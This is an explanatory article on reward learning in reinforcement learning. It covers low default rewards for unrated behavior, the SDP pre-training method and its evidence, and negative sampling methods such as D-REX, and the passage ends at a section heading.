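# Treating Unlabeled Behavior as Bad in Reward Learning

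## Why every reward model needs a value for unrated behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and adjusting it toward behavior that earns a higher numerical score, the reward. A programmer can write down the reward for some tasks, such as a video game with points, but nobody knows how to do this for others, such as scrambling an egg or answering a question helpfully. For those tasks, researchers use reward learning. They collect human judgments of behavior, fit a function that predicts those judgments, and use its output as the reward.

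People can judge only a small part of what an agent does, but training needs a reward for every step. Many methods therefore give a low reward to unlabeled behavior (behavior with no rating, comparison or reward value attached) until evidence suggests it deserves a higher one. This default saves human labor, but it also discourages good behavior that nobody judged.

### From human judgments to rewards

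An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (the position of a robot's joints, say) and actions. Researchers usually cut trajectories into short segments before showing them to people. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

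A reward model is a learned function, r̂(s, a), that takes a state and an action and outputs a reward, standing in for a human judge during training. People commonly train reward models on three kinds of label, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines. In a demonstration, a person performs the task. In a pairwise comparison, a person marks one of two segments as better, or both as equal. In a numerical rating, a person scores a single segment, for example from 1 to 10.

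Comparisons enter the reward model through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. It turns the predicted rewards of two segments, σ¹ and σ², into a probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

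If two segments have equal predicted totals, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make people's choices as probable as possible. Training on ratings is simpler, because it only reduces the average squared difference between each segment's human score yᵢ and the model's predicted total.

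$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( y_i - \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t) \Big)^2$$

A demonstration comes with neither a rating nor an alternative to compare it with, so training a reward model on it requires something to rank below it. Metz and colleagues pair each demonstration with a segment of random behavior and record the demonstration as preferred. The result looks like ordinary preference data, but nobody judged the random segment, which the method ranks lower by default. In their experiments, random segments worked better for this purpose than other imperfect behavior did.

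### A number for everything else

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task to train simulated robots nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did. Each comparison showed two clips of one to two seconds, so raters saw at most about 47 minutes of footage per task. Across all the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest.

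A reward model can score behavior that no one has rated because a neural network outputs a number for any input, even one unlike its training data. Before training, that number depends on randomly chosen weights. Muslimani and Taylor (2025) make this point about unrated poor behavior in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*: without some prior, the reward model starts with random estimates for it, and only human feedback can improve them. These estimates matter because the agent begins learning from them at once. On Atari, Christiano's team trained the reward model for 200 passes over an initial batch of comparisons before letting the agent learn, to lower the risk of irreversibly locking the agent into a bad policy.

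More labels of the same kind do not always determine the value of unrated behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain compatible with each kind of data when the supply is unlimited. Demonstrations from a perfect expert leave the reward almost free in states the expert never visits, except that a detour into those states must not look better than what the expert did. The value there therefore has to come from something other than the data. If the designer does not choose it, it will depend on the network's starting weights and how the network generalizes.

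### Four possible defaults

The simplest choice is to give unrated behavior the lowest reward. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give every unlabeled step the task's minimum reward, which they rescale to 0. A value assigned by a rule or a model, rather than by a person or the environment, is a pseudo-label. Muslimani and Taylor use the same pseudo-label to train a reward model on random behavior before they collect any human feedback.

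Giving unrated behavior an average reward looks like the neutral alternative. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested algorithms on standard collections of recorded behavior, replacing every reward first with the collection's average and then with zero. Many algorithms still performed surprisingly well under both. Where a collection held only expert behavior, an algorithm could do well without reward information by staying close to the recordings. On a maze task whose recordings showed an agent traveling to randomly chosen goals, both constants hurt performance badly. The experiment erased the true labels too, so it is a harsher test than filling in missing ones. It is also a reason for caution about benchmarks, because a constant default can score well on recordings where almost any reward would have worked.

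The reward model's own prediction uses more information than either constant, but it is only as good as the model's generalization, which can fail in odd ways. When Christiano's team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the model captured part of the true reward, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. In tasks that give reward only for success, every reward the agent collects before its first success is the same. A model fitted to those rewards will tend to predict that same low value everywhere, which is equivalent to using the minimum default.

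An optimistic approach assigns unlabeled behavior a high reward at first. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a bonus to the model's predicted reward. The bonus is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks with experience, which draws the agent toward places that appear in old recordings. The resulting labels are often wrong at first, but they fall toward the true reward as the agent visits those places. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't correct its labels this way.

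### The base-rate calculation

The error from a low default depends mostly on how much of the unlabeled behavior is good. Suppose a share p of unlabeled segments is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Giving them all the same value c produces a mean squared error of p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals p when c = 0. The best constant is c = p, with an error of p(1 − p).

| Value given to all unlabeled segments | Error when p = 0.05 | Error when p = 0.4 |
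|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| p (true average) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (maximum) | 0.95 | 0.60 |

At p = 0.05, using the true average instead of the low default would cut the error by only a twentieth, from 0.05 to 0.0475. At p = 0.4, it would cut it by two fifths. The low default is therefore nearly the best constant when good behavior is rare, but becomes a poor choice as good behavior gets more common.

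In practice the learner does not know p and has to estimate it. The average of the labeled data is a fair estimate if the labeled segments are a random sample, as in the robotics setting Yu and colleagues describe, where engineers can annotate only a uniformly selected fraction of a large collection. It is a bad estimate if people chose promising segments to label. Suppose half of the labeled segments are good but only 5% of the unlabeled ones are. Assigning the labeled average of 0.5 to the unlabeled segments gives an error of 0.25, five times the error from assigning 0. In general, a positive constant c has a lower error than 0 only when c is less than 2p.

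A small average error can still include many mistakes. Among a million unlabeled segments with p = 0.05, the low default marks 50,000 good ones as bad. No constant can distinguish these false negatives from the other 950,000 segments. They do little harm to the policy if people have already labeled plenty of similar successes, but they can do much more if they are the only examples of a better way to do the task. The average error does not measure this harm.

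### Low compared with what

The calculation assumed that 0 means "bad." On a scale from −1 to 0, though, 0 is the highest reward. Christiano's team shifted their learned rewards to average zero, and on that scale a pseudo-label of 0 would be the average reward rather than the minimum.

They were free to shift the rewards because comparisons of equally long segments do not determine a zero point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, spell out why. Add a constant c to the reward of every step, and the total of a segment with k steps rises by c × k. Both segments in the comparison rise by the same amount, the difference between them stays put, and the Bradley–Terry probability does not move. No quantity of such comparisons can reveal c. (Skalse and colleagues reach a more favorable result for comparisons, but they allow segments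 of different lengths, including a comparison between one step and nothing at all.)

If every episode lasts equally long, c doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still affect learning. Many algorithms train a second network to predict the return that follows each action, and its predictions typically start near zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to all rewards is equivalent to changing that starting point. With γ = 0.99, an extra +1 per step raises the true values by 100. Predictions for actions missing from the data stay near zero, so those actions look poor by comparison. A negative shift makes untried actions look attractive instead.

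When the agent can end an episode, the default reward for unrated behavior can change the best policy. Take a task with nine unrated steps of travel and a final step worth +5. If the default is the lowest reward on the scale, say −1, finishing the task is worth −9 + 5 = −4. Stopping at once is worth 0, so the best policy is to quit. With a default of 0, finishing is worth +5, so the agent should finish. With a default of +0.5, finishing is worth 9.5, but another hundred steps of wandering would add 50, so without discounting the agent does best never to arrive. Knox and colleagues describe the same reversal in a grid world where each step on the way to a goal gives a reward of −1. If that reward is made positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal. In their experiments on grid worlds where episodes could end, standard preference learning performed catastrophically until they corrected for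 this, with both human and simulated preferences.

The example also shows that rescaling rewards to set the minimum to 0 can change which choice is better. Adding 1 to every reward in the nine-step task makes the task worth +6 while stopping stays at 0, so the task becomes the better choice. Rescaling is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, or when the state after the end also receives the extra point.

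Researchers in imitation learning ran into this early, because many of their methods derive rewards from a classifier that separates an expert's steps from the agent's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed that these methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. One common reward formula is always positive, which favors staying alive, and another is always negative, which favors ending early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias. Their example of an ideal classifier shows that a default of 0 does not necessarily prevent stalling. The classifier gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and 0 for anything else, so circling just short of the goal yields at least as much reward as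 finishing whenever the discount factor γ is about 0.62 or more, and γ is commonly set to 0.99.

Their experiments show how much the reward's sign alone can affect what agents learn. With the classifier frozen at "50% expert," the negative formula gives a reward of about −0.69 at every step, which carries no information about the expert. Agents still learned the task in simple grid worlds where only reaching the goal ended the episode. Where other events also ended it, such as touching lava or opening the wrong door, agents trained with the negative formula learned worse policies even with a working classifier.

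Christiano's team avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tried a less drastic fix. They let segments continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each step after it, so that the comparisons contain a fixed reference point. In 30 random grid worlds, this brought the best learned value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias toward or against ending the episode often remains.

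Numerical ratings have a zero point, but it depends on the questionnaire's scale. On a 1-to-10 scale with 50-step segments, even the worst rating gives an average reward of +0.02 per step. A pseudo-label of 0 is therefore lower than the reward for the worst behavior any rater saw. Because every rated step has a positive average reward, an agent that can prolong its episodes also has a reason to do so.

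### Why the label is missing

The share p also depends on how a segment ended up unlabeled. Christiano's procedure produced unlabeled behavior in more than one way, and the low default suits some of these cases better than others.

Most of the agent's behavior never reached a rater. The team could make only a few queries, so it sent raters the pairs of segments on which several reward models disagreed most. The models agreed more on the segments left out, and may all have predicted success for some of them. Those segments are unlabeled because of the query limit and the selection rule. If the team had selected segments at random, p, the probability that a segment is successful, would be the same for unlabeled segments as for labeled ones, and it could be high for a competent agent.

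Other segments reached a rater who gave no usable answer. Christiano's raters could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the team then dropped the pair from the data. A person did look at these clips, so the missing rating may carry some information, but a confusing pair can contain an excellent clip. How informative a missing rating is depends on why raters don't give one.

The low default suits random policies best, because an agent that moves its joints at random will almost never walk or open a drawer. For their pseudo-labels, Muslimani and Taylor want segments in which every step earns close to the minimum reward. They cannot check this without the true reward, so they collect behavior they expect to qualify, such as that of a random policy. Whether it does qualify depends on the task as well as the policy. If random play succeeds four times in ten, p is 0.4.

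## Pre-training a reward model on random behavior labeled with the lowest reward

Muslimani and Taylor call their method Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP). An untrained agent acts at random for 50,000 steps, and the reward model learns to give each step the lowest reward in the task. The model therefore already gives random behavior low reward when people start giving feedback, so they don't have to teach it that. SDP is an addition to other reward-learning algorithms, and in most of the experiments it extends PEBBLE or an algorithm derived from it.

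### PEBBLE, the base algorithm

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to train agents with fewer comparisons than Christiano's team had needed. Christiano's team used algorithms that train on fresh experience and then discard it. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores the agent's past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains on random samples from it.

Reuse causes a problem when the reward model keeps changing. SAC's return-predicting network is the critic, Q. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, SAC trains it by shrinking

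$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

where s′ is the next state, V is its estimated value, and r is whatever reward the buffer holds for that step. If an outdated reward model produced r, the critic learns an outdated value. PEBBLE's remedy is to overwrite every stored reward with the current model's prediction, r ← r̂(s, a), each time the model changes. On a task where a four-legged robot must walk, this relabeling improved performance significantly.

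PEBBLE also delays the first question to a human. An untrained agent moves at random, and Lee and colleagues expected people to find clips of random motion hard to compare. So the agent first spends a period exploring, with a reward that depends only on how far each state lies from similar states it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here sᵏ is the k-th closest state in the buffer. The agent visits a wider range of states, and the first clips show more varied behavior. On the four-legged robot, this phase improved the final result beyond what relabeling had achieved.

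With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it compares on PEBBLE, including its relabeling.

### SDP step by step

PEBBLE treats random behavior as a poor thing to show people. Muslimani and Taylor agree, but they use it as training data that needs no human labeling.

1. Run a random policy for 50,000 steps and record each state and action.
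2. Label every recorded step with the task's minimum reward, which they take to be 0.
3. Train the reward model to output that value on those steps, by minimizing the squared error.
4. Copy the labeled steps into the agent's replay buffer, but leave the pool of clips for human review empty.
5. Let the agent act and learn for 5,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the task. The pre-trained model scores these new steps, which go into both the buffer and the review pool.
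6. Start asking for feedback on clips from the pool, and continue with the base algorithm.

Steps 1 to 3 only set the reward model's starting weights. The model later trains on human judgments without the pseudo-labeled behavior, so this training does not hold that behavior's predicted reward at 0. If people's choices suggest that some of the behavior was good, training can raise its predicted reward.

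Steps 4 and 5 change the behavior people see. At this stage the reward model has learned only that random behavior is worth 0, so the agent can learn to behave differently but has no information about what to do instead. Muslimani and Taylor compared the agent's states before and after this phase on a door-opening task and found that the distribution had shifted. This means the first questions cover behavior the model has not already learned to score, though it doesn't show that the behavior improved.

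In six of the nine tasks, they also gave the lowest label to the 9,000 steps from PEBBLE's exploration phase. The agent seeks out unfamiliar states in that phase, so assuming its behavior is bad is less safe than assuming the same of a random policy. They decided separately for each task whether to label these steps this way.

Comparisons of equally long segments cannot fix a zero point, so a label of 0 is low only if the network's other outputs are higher. For most tasks, the network's final layer compresses values below zero, which puts 0 close to the lowest possible output. On three tasks, the outputs instead range from −1 to 1, with 0 in the middle. SDP also produced large gains on those three, even though 0 is not low there. A plausible reason is that pre-training removes the random differences between the scores an untrained network gives to worthless steps, so the agent doesn't pursue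 steps that score higher only by chance. Numerical ratings avoid the zero-point problem because the simulated ratings start at 0, which puts the pseudo-labels at the bottom of the same scale.

### Results with a simulated teacher

Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP on nine simulated robot tasks. Four were from the DeepMind Control Suite (walking on two legs, walking on four, running like a cheetah, and swinging up a pole on a cart), and five were from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects such as drawers and door locks. The teacher was a program that marked the segment with the higher true reward as preferred.

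They added SDP to PEBBLE and to three algorithms built on it. RUNE adds an exploration bonus, SURF generates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions, and MRN uses the critic's performance to train the reward model. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 comparisons.

| Task and feedback | Base method | Without SDP | With SDP | Significant gain in final performance |
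|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 100 preferences | PEBBLE | 174 | 490 | Yes |
| Walker-walk, 100 ratings | PEBBLE adapted to ratings | 363 | 931 | Yes |
| Quadruped-walk, 500 preferences | PEBBLE | 350 | 753 | Yes |
| Cheetah-run, 200 preferences | PEBBLE | 583 | 705 | No, but it learned faster |
| Hammer, 7,500 preferences | PEBBLE | 10% | 66% | Yes |
| Window-open, 200 preferences | PEBBLE | 34% | 54% | No |
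| Cheetah-run, 200 preferences | RUNE | 682 | 617 | No |
| Door-lock, 500 preferences | RUNE | 62% | 40% | No |
| Door-lock, 500 preferences | SURF | 70% | 60% | No |

(The first four tasks and RUNE's Cheetah-run use the total true reward per episode, and the others use the success rate.)

SAC with access to the true reward scored 961 on Walker-walk. With SDP, the agent got about halfway to that score using 100 preferences and almost all the way using 100 ratings. Ratings from this teacher are unusually informative because each one is the exact sum of the true rewards in the segment, which a person scoring clips from 1 to 10 could not supply. In their 2024 preprint, Muslimani and Taylor tested a less reliable teacher by adding random noise to ratings and reversing 10% of preferences. Both SDP and its baselines got worse, but SDP still outperformed the baselines.

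SDP significantly improved PEBBLE on eight of nine tasks, but MRN on only four. On Cheetah-run, only one of four algorithms gained significantly, perhaps because they already did fairly well there without SDP. SAC with the true reward scored 794 on that task in the preprint, while RUNE and MRN without SDP scored 682 and 728 in the published results. Labeling random behavior with a low reward can only save feedback that the algorithm would otherwise have needed. Muslimani and Taylor varied the number of queries from 60 to 200 and found SDP ahead throughout, but they didn't test the 1,400 comparisons with which PEBBLE alone had matched SAC.

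### How far to trust the 23

Five runs per combination is a small sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis of a popular Atari benchmark, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that a useless change looks beneficial about half the time if researchers compare raw averages from five runs. Muslimani and Taylor used significance tests, which is better than comparing raw averages alone.

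The published averages and error margins reproduce the p-values only if the tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for improvement. With two-sided tests at the 5% threshold, 20 of the 36 comparisons would remain significant. If SDP had no effect, chance would produce about two to four significant results, so the overall finding is sound. Individual entries are less reliable. On a door-unlocking task, a rise from 26% to 36% with RUNE is marked as significant, but a rise from 20% to 80% with SURF isn't. The two p-values were probably swapped, which would leave the total of 23 significant results unchanged.

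Muslimani and Taylor also report that SDP never significantly hurt performance. Average final performance fell in three of the 36 comparisons, all in the table above, and none of the drops is significant even when the test is reversed to look for harm. But RUNE's success rates on Door-lock, 62% and 40%, each have a margin of error of more than 30 points, so an experiment this small could easily have missed a real drop of 20 points. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm on a task can take hundreds to thousands of runs per algorithm.

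The choice of tasks also affected the results somewhat. The preprint tested three base algorithms on nine tasks and found significant gains in 15 of 27 comparisons. On one of those tasks, Door-open, SDP made no significant difference to any of the three algorithms, though average success fell from 80% to 56% with RUNE and from 100% to 86% with SURF. The published version replaces Door-open with Cartpole-swingup, where all four of its algorithms improved significantly. Without Cartpole-swingup, the published version has significant gains in 19 of 32 comparisons, still a majority.

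The baselines received the same 50,000 random steps, for use by both the reward model and the agent, so SDP's advantage does not come from extra experience. Some of it may come from better questions to the teacher. If the random steps entered the baselines' review pools, part of their small question budget would have gone to comparisons of random clips. SDP is partly meant to avoid such questions, but simply excluding random behavior from the questions might give some of the same benefit without pseudo-labels.

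### People as teachers

Simulated teachers are more consistent than people, and Muslimani and Taylor think too few researchers check how their algorithms perform with human teachers. In their survey of 45 preference learning studies from 2012 to 2024, fewer than half had tested the algorithm on anyone other than the study's own authors.

Their own study had 16 participants. Seven trained an agent to swing up and balance a pendulum, using 40 preferences per run, and twelve did the same for a pole on a cart, using 48 (three people did both). Each participant gave preferences for one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE, comparing pairs of two-second clips in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. On the cart task, the agents ended up performing about as well as with the simulated teacher, or slightly better.

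According to the participants' instructions, a pole spinning rapidly in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. An agent that applies random forces probably leaves the pole hanging most of the time, so the behavior pseudo-labeled with the lowest reward was likely not the worst by that standard. This mismatch caused no visible problem, and it didn't have to, because later comparisons can push the reward for spinning below that of the random steps.

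Muslimani and Taylor picked these two tasks because an agent can learn them from few preferences. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. SDP was found to work equally well across demographic groups, but some of those groups were very small. On the cart task, for example, participants with at least a bachelor's degree averaged a learning score of about 11,000, compared with about 6,200 for those with a high school diploma. The difference was not significant, but the high school group had only three people in the whole study.

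### What the ablations isolate

When Muslimani and Taylor removed either the reward-model pre-training or the agent's unsupervised practice before feedback, performance fell on both Walker-walk with ratings and Cheetah-run with preferences. In another test, they followed Yu and colleagues' method for offline data, which adds steps labeled with zero reward to the replay buffer but doesn't train the reward model on them, and then ran PEBBLE as usual. The agent scored 104 on Walker-walk, compared with 490 for full SDP. It may have done worse than plain PEBBLE, which scored 174, though the margins of error overlap.

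They also tested whether a reward model that outputs 0 everywhere would do as well. They made one by setting all of the model's weights to zero, and it performed much worse. This is a weak test, because when every weight and bias in a network of this kind is zero, training can only change the constant added at the output. The model can never learn to tell one behavior from another, so it would fail whether or not low initial rewards were helpful.

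In the fake-data test, Muslimani and Taylor pre-trained the reward model on 50,000 vectors of random numbers instead of real steps, labeled them all 0, and kept the rest of SDP the same. The network stayed trainable and learned to output 0, but the agents ended up performing significantly worse. The benefit must therefore depend on which inputs the model learns to give low rewards. Random numbers don't resemble a robot's joint angles and speeds, so learning to score them as 0 leaves the scores for real flailing more or less arbitrary. The amount of real data also mattered. On Walker-walk, 5,000 steps gave the worst results, and 15,000 or 50,000 did better.

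### Correcting the labels later

Every algorithm in the SDP experiments uses PEBBLE's relabeling, so the zeros in the replay buffer are temporary. After the first round of feedback, the updated reward model rescores the random steps along with the rest of the buffer. If people preferred clips where the robot raised its torso off the ground, random steps with a raised torso will probably get higher rewards too.

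When Muslimani and Taylor left the rewards of the random steps at 0 throughout training, performance on Walker-walk got worse. Those steps make up less than a tenth of the buffer by the end of a 500,000-step run, but their share is much larger early in training, when the critic bases its first estimates on them.

Relabeling can correct the original random steps only through the reward model's generalization, because people review the agent's new behavior and not those steps. If nobody reviews behavior similar to a random step, its label will tend to stay near 0.

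To test a deliberately bad choice of data, Muslimani and Taylor labeled steps from a fully trained cheetah agent with a reward of 0, then ran SDP as normal. The method failed. The standard algorithm includes relabeling, but this was not enough to overcome a reward model that had first learned to give good running a reward of 0.

The experiments barely cover the wide range between random and expert behavior. The closest evidence comes from a test with data from related tasks. To train a robot to walk, for instance, Muslimani and Taylor used steps from a policy that had partly learned to stand, all labeled 0. On the tasks they were trained for, these policies scored about 15% to 20% of what a fully trained policy gets. Standing up is part of walking, so some of the zeros were surely too low, but SDP performed about as well as it did with random data. Nobody has published results for policies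 at 40% or 60%, so it is unknown how good the policy can be before the method starts to do harm.

### Does random behavior really earn the minimum?

Muslimani and Taylor defend their pseudo-label by measuring the true reward of random steps. They report histograms for three tasks in which a step can earn at most 1. A clip has 50 steps, so the label could underrate a clip by at most 50 times the highest reward observed for a step.

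| Task | True reward of random steps | Largest possible error per clip | Algorithms with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 0 to 0.007 | 0.35 | 1 of 4 |
| Walker-walk | 0.0015 to 0.29 | 14.6 | 4 of 4 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0 to 0.9997 | 50 | 3 of 4 |

The lowest-reward label is almost exactly right for the random data on Cheetah-run, but on Quadruped-walk at least one random step earned nearly the full reward. The reward depends on what the robot is doing at a given instant, so a lurch in the right direction can briefly score like walking. Muslimani and Taylor's condition for suitable data allows each step's reward to exceed the minimum by a small margin, ε. An ε of 0.01 covers all the random data on Cheetah-run, while Quadruped-walk would need an ε of about 1, which is the full range of the reward.

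The preprint reports that most of the random steps earned close to 0, so its conclusion that the label introduces little error is still reasonable on average, though not for every step. The histograms cover only three of the nine tasks, leaving out the robot-arm tasks and the pole on the cart.

The last column of the table fits their explanation less well. Cheetah-run gained the least, but it should have gained the most if SDP worked because its labels were accurate. Quadruped-walk had the least accurate labels, yet it improved with three of the four algorithms. How much an algorithm still has to learn about bad behavior seems to matter more than whether the pseudo-labels are exactly right, as long as large errors are rare.

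### Tasks that would break it

SDP would work poorly on tasks that begin in a good state. If a pole starts upright and the agent only has to keep it there, a random policy will balance it for a while, and those first moments look just like success. The reward model would learn to assign a reward of 0 to an upright pole. None of the nine tasks starts this way. In both pole tasks in the user study, the agent has to swing the pole up, which random motion seldom achieves.

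Large penalties would cause a different problem. Suppose a driving task gives +1 for each step in the lane, −0.1 for each step outside it and −100 for a crash. The minimum reward is −100, so SDP would label 50,000 steps of mostly harmless swerving as if each were a crash. The reward model would then start out unable to distinguish swerving from crashing. Labeling the steps with a typical reward for random behavior, about −0.1, would avoid this, but someone would have to know that number. SDP is meant for tasks where nobody has written down a reward function, so even the minimum reward would have to be guessed, without an existing reward scale.

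Labeling old logs with the lowest reward is riskier than labeling random behavior that way, because the logs are more likely to contain good behavior. If a company has years of recordings from a robot arm, its engineers presumably kept the arm running because it often succeeded. Labeling all those recordings 0 would be closer to the failed cheetah experiment than to the successful ones.

### Reception and alternatives since 2025

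No independent replication of SDP appears to have been published by late 2026, and papers on newer methods don't always compare against it. *PB²* (2025), which uses a population of agents to search for informative comparisons, is evaluated against PEBBLE and RUNE but not SDP. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists SDP among techniques for reducing the number of preferences needed or improving policy learning. Its new method replaces the loss function used to train reward models on comparisons and has no pre-training on random data.

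*UBP2* (2026) argues that learning from scratch, with no earlier interactions, is a more realistic test of how much feedback a method needs. The paper is objecting to pre-collected data and pre-trained models in general, but the objection also applies to SDP. It is weak in simulation, because 50,000 random steps are only 5% to 10% of the training run and SDP's baselines had them too. It is stronger for physical robots, because 50,000 steps take about 33 minutes at the speed of the clips in the user study, and that much random motion can damage a machine or its surroundings.

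Other methods use early behavior without assuming it is bad. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fills the replay buffer by rewarding exploration, as PEBBLE does, and trains no reward model until feedback begins. Its feedback comes from a vision-language model, an AI system that evaluates images, so judgments are cheaper and there is less reason to accept the errors of a pseudo-label. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed, hand-written reward and corrects it by comparing the resulting behavior with that of a reference policy. Replacing a sensible reference policy with a random one left performance largely unchanged. Random behavior was useful there because it covered many different situations, and its quality was determined by comparisons, which someone has to make, rather than by a rule.

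A designer who knows more about the task can also give the reward model a better start than a flat zero. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) begins with a rough hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. In a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, it learned to open a window faster and more reliably than PEBBLE. The volunteers could see a reward total above each clip, which probably made their choices more consistent. *TW-CRL* (2025) also assumes that failed attempts are bad, but treats each one as a gradual approach to a bad final state. Early steps, which a successful attempt may share, can then be penalized less than the last ones. Unlike SDP, this method requires knowing which attempts failed.

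## Constructing low-reward examples by negative sampling

SDP starts from bad behavior and lets people supply good examples later. Demonstrations, by contrast, show only success, so a reward model trained on them alone can fit them perfectly by giving everything the highest score. If nobody has recorded failures, the designer has to create examples for the reward model to score lower, a practice researchers call negative sampling. These negatives can come from the agent's own attempts or, for language models, from answers the model writes, but most of the methods below make them from random actions or by altering the demonstrations. What the reward model learns depends on how the negatives differ from the demonstrations.

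### Random behavior as the losing side

Metz and colleagues rank each demonstration above a random segment, and they tested this method in simulation. Fully trained agents replaced human demonstrators, and each demonstration was a clip of up to 50 steps. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, agents trained this way did better than those trained on any of the study's five other kinds of feedback. Random behavior probably worked better than other imperfect behavior because short clips from a mediocre agent can be as good as an expert's. A walking robot that falls after 200 steps may walk well for the first 50, so ranking that clip below a demonstration would penalize good walking.

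The model soon learns very little from comparing demonstrations with random behavior. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the size of each training update is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the demonstration is preferred. When the two scores are equal, 1 − P is 0.5, but when the demonstration scores five points higher, it is only 0.007. By then the model can tell purposeful movement from random movement, but it may still be unable to tell a good attempt from a clumsy one.

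*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns 0 to every step of a random policy and progress values rising from 0 to 1 to an expert's steps. Its five environments are text-based and include household chores and an online shop. The paper also adds random steps to the beginning and end of expert recordings so that a model can't predict the reward from the recording's length.

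Small language models trained on data from one environment had an average error of 0.29 in that environment and 0.60 in the other four. On this scale, 0 means that predictions track the true reward perfectly and 0.71 means no correlation. A baseline whose score rises over time regardless of what the agent does had an error of 0.54, so the trained models did worse than the baseline outside their own environment. The random negatives may not be the cause of the poor transfer, since the expert examples also came from a single environment.

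### Ranking behavior by its noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, a method that covers the range between expert and random behavior by using many levels of noise and ranking them. Earlier researchers had contrasted demonstrations with random or slightly perturbed trajectories, but at only one level of noise.

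1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrated actions.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step, the copy takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise.
3. Record several attempts at each level.
4. For any two attempts from different levels, mark the less noisy one as preferred.
5. Train a reward model on these comparisons, and then train a new agent on its output.

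The team recorded five attempts at each of 20 noise levels for two simulated robots, and 20 attempts at each of five noise levels for seven Atari games. Both setups give 100 attempts, which produce thousands of comparisons without human ranking.

A ranking carries more information than a single contrast. If a robot's speed falls steadily as noise rises, the reward model can learn to reward higher speeds more, including speeds the demonstrator never reached. The agent can therefore surpass the demonstrator, which is the purpose of the method. Features that are equally common at every noise level get little weight.

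D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Its simulated cheetah scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration, and its Breakout agent averaged 95, compared with 59 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points but the D-REX agent lost by 9.5 on average, and a reward of +1 for every step of play worked better. These figures come from the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, which someone without access to the true reward could not do.

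The labels depend on the assumption that more noise makes behavior worse. Brown and colleagues checked this against the true reward and found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. But the labels compare single attempts, and the noise levels can be only five percentage points apart, so an attempt at 15% noise can easily beat one at 10%. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains. Noise could even improve behavior, for instance by freeing a robot whose copied policy keeps pushing against a door frame.

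The number of comparisons can also create false confidence in the learned reward. Brown's team calculated that, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, about seven randomly chosen correct comparisons remove 99% of the ambiguity. But the comparisons in D-REX are far from random, because they all compare one policy with degraded versions of itself.

### Lowering reward with distance

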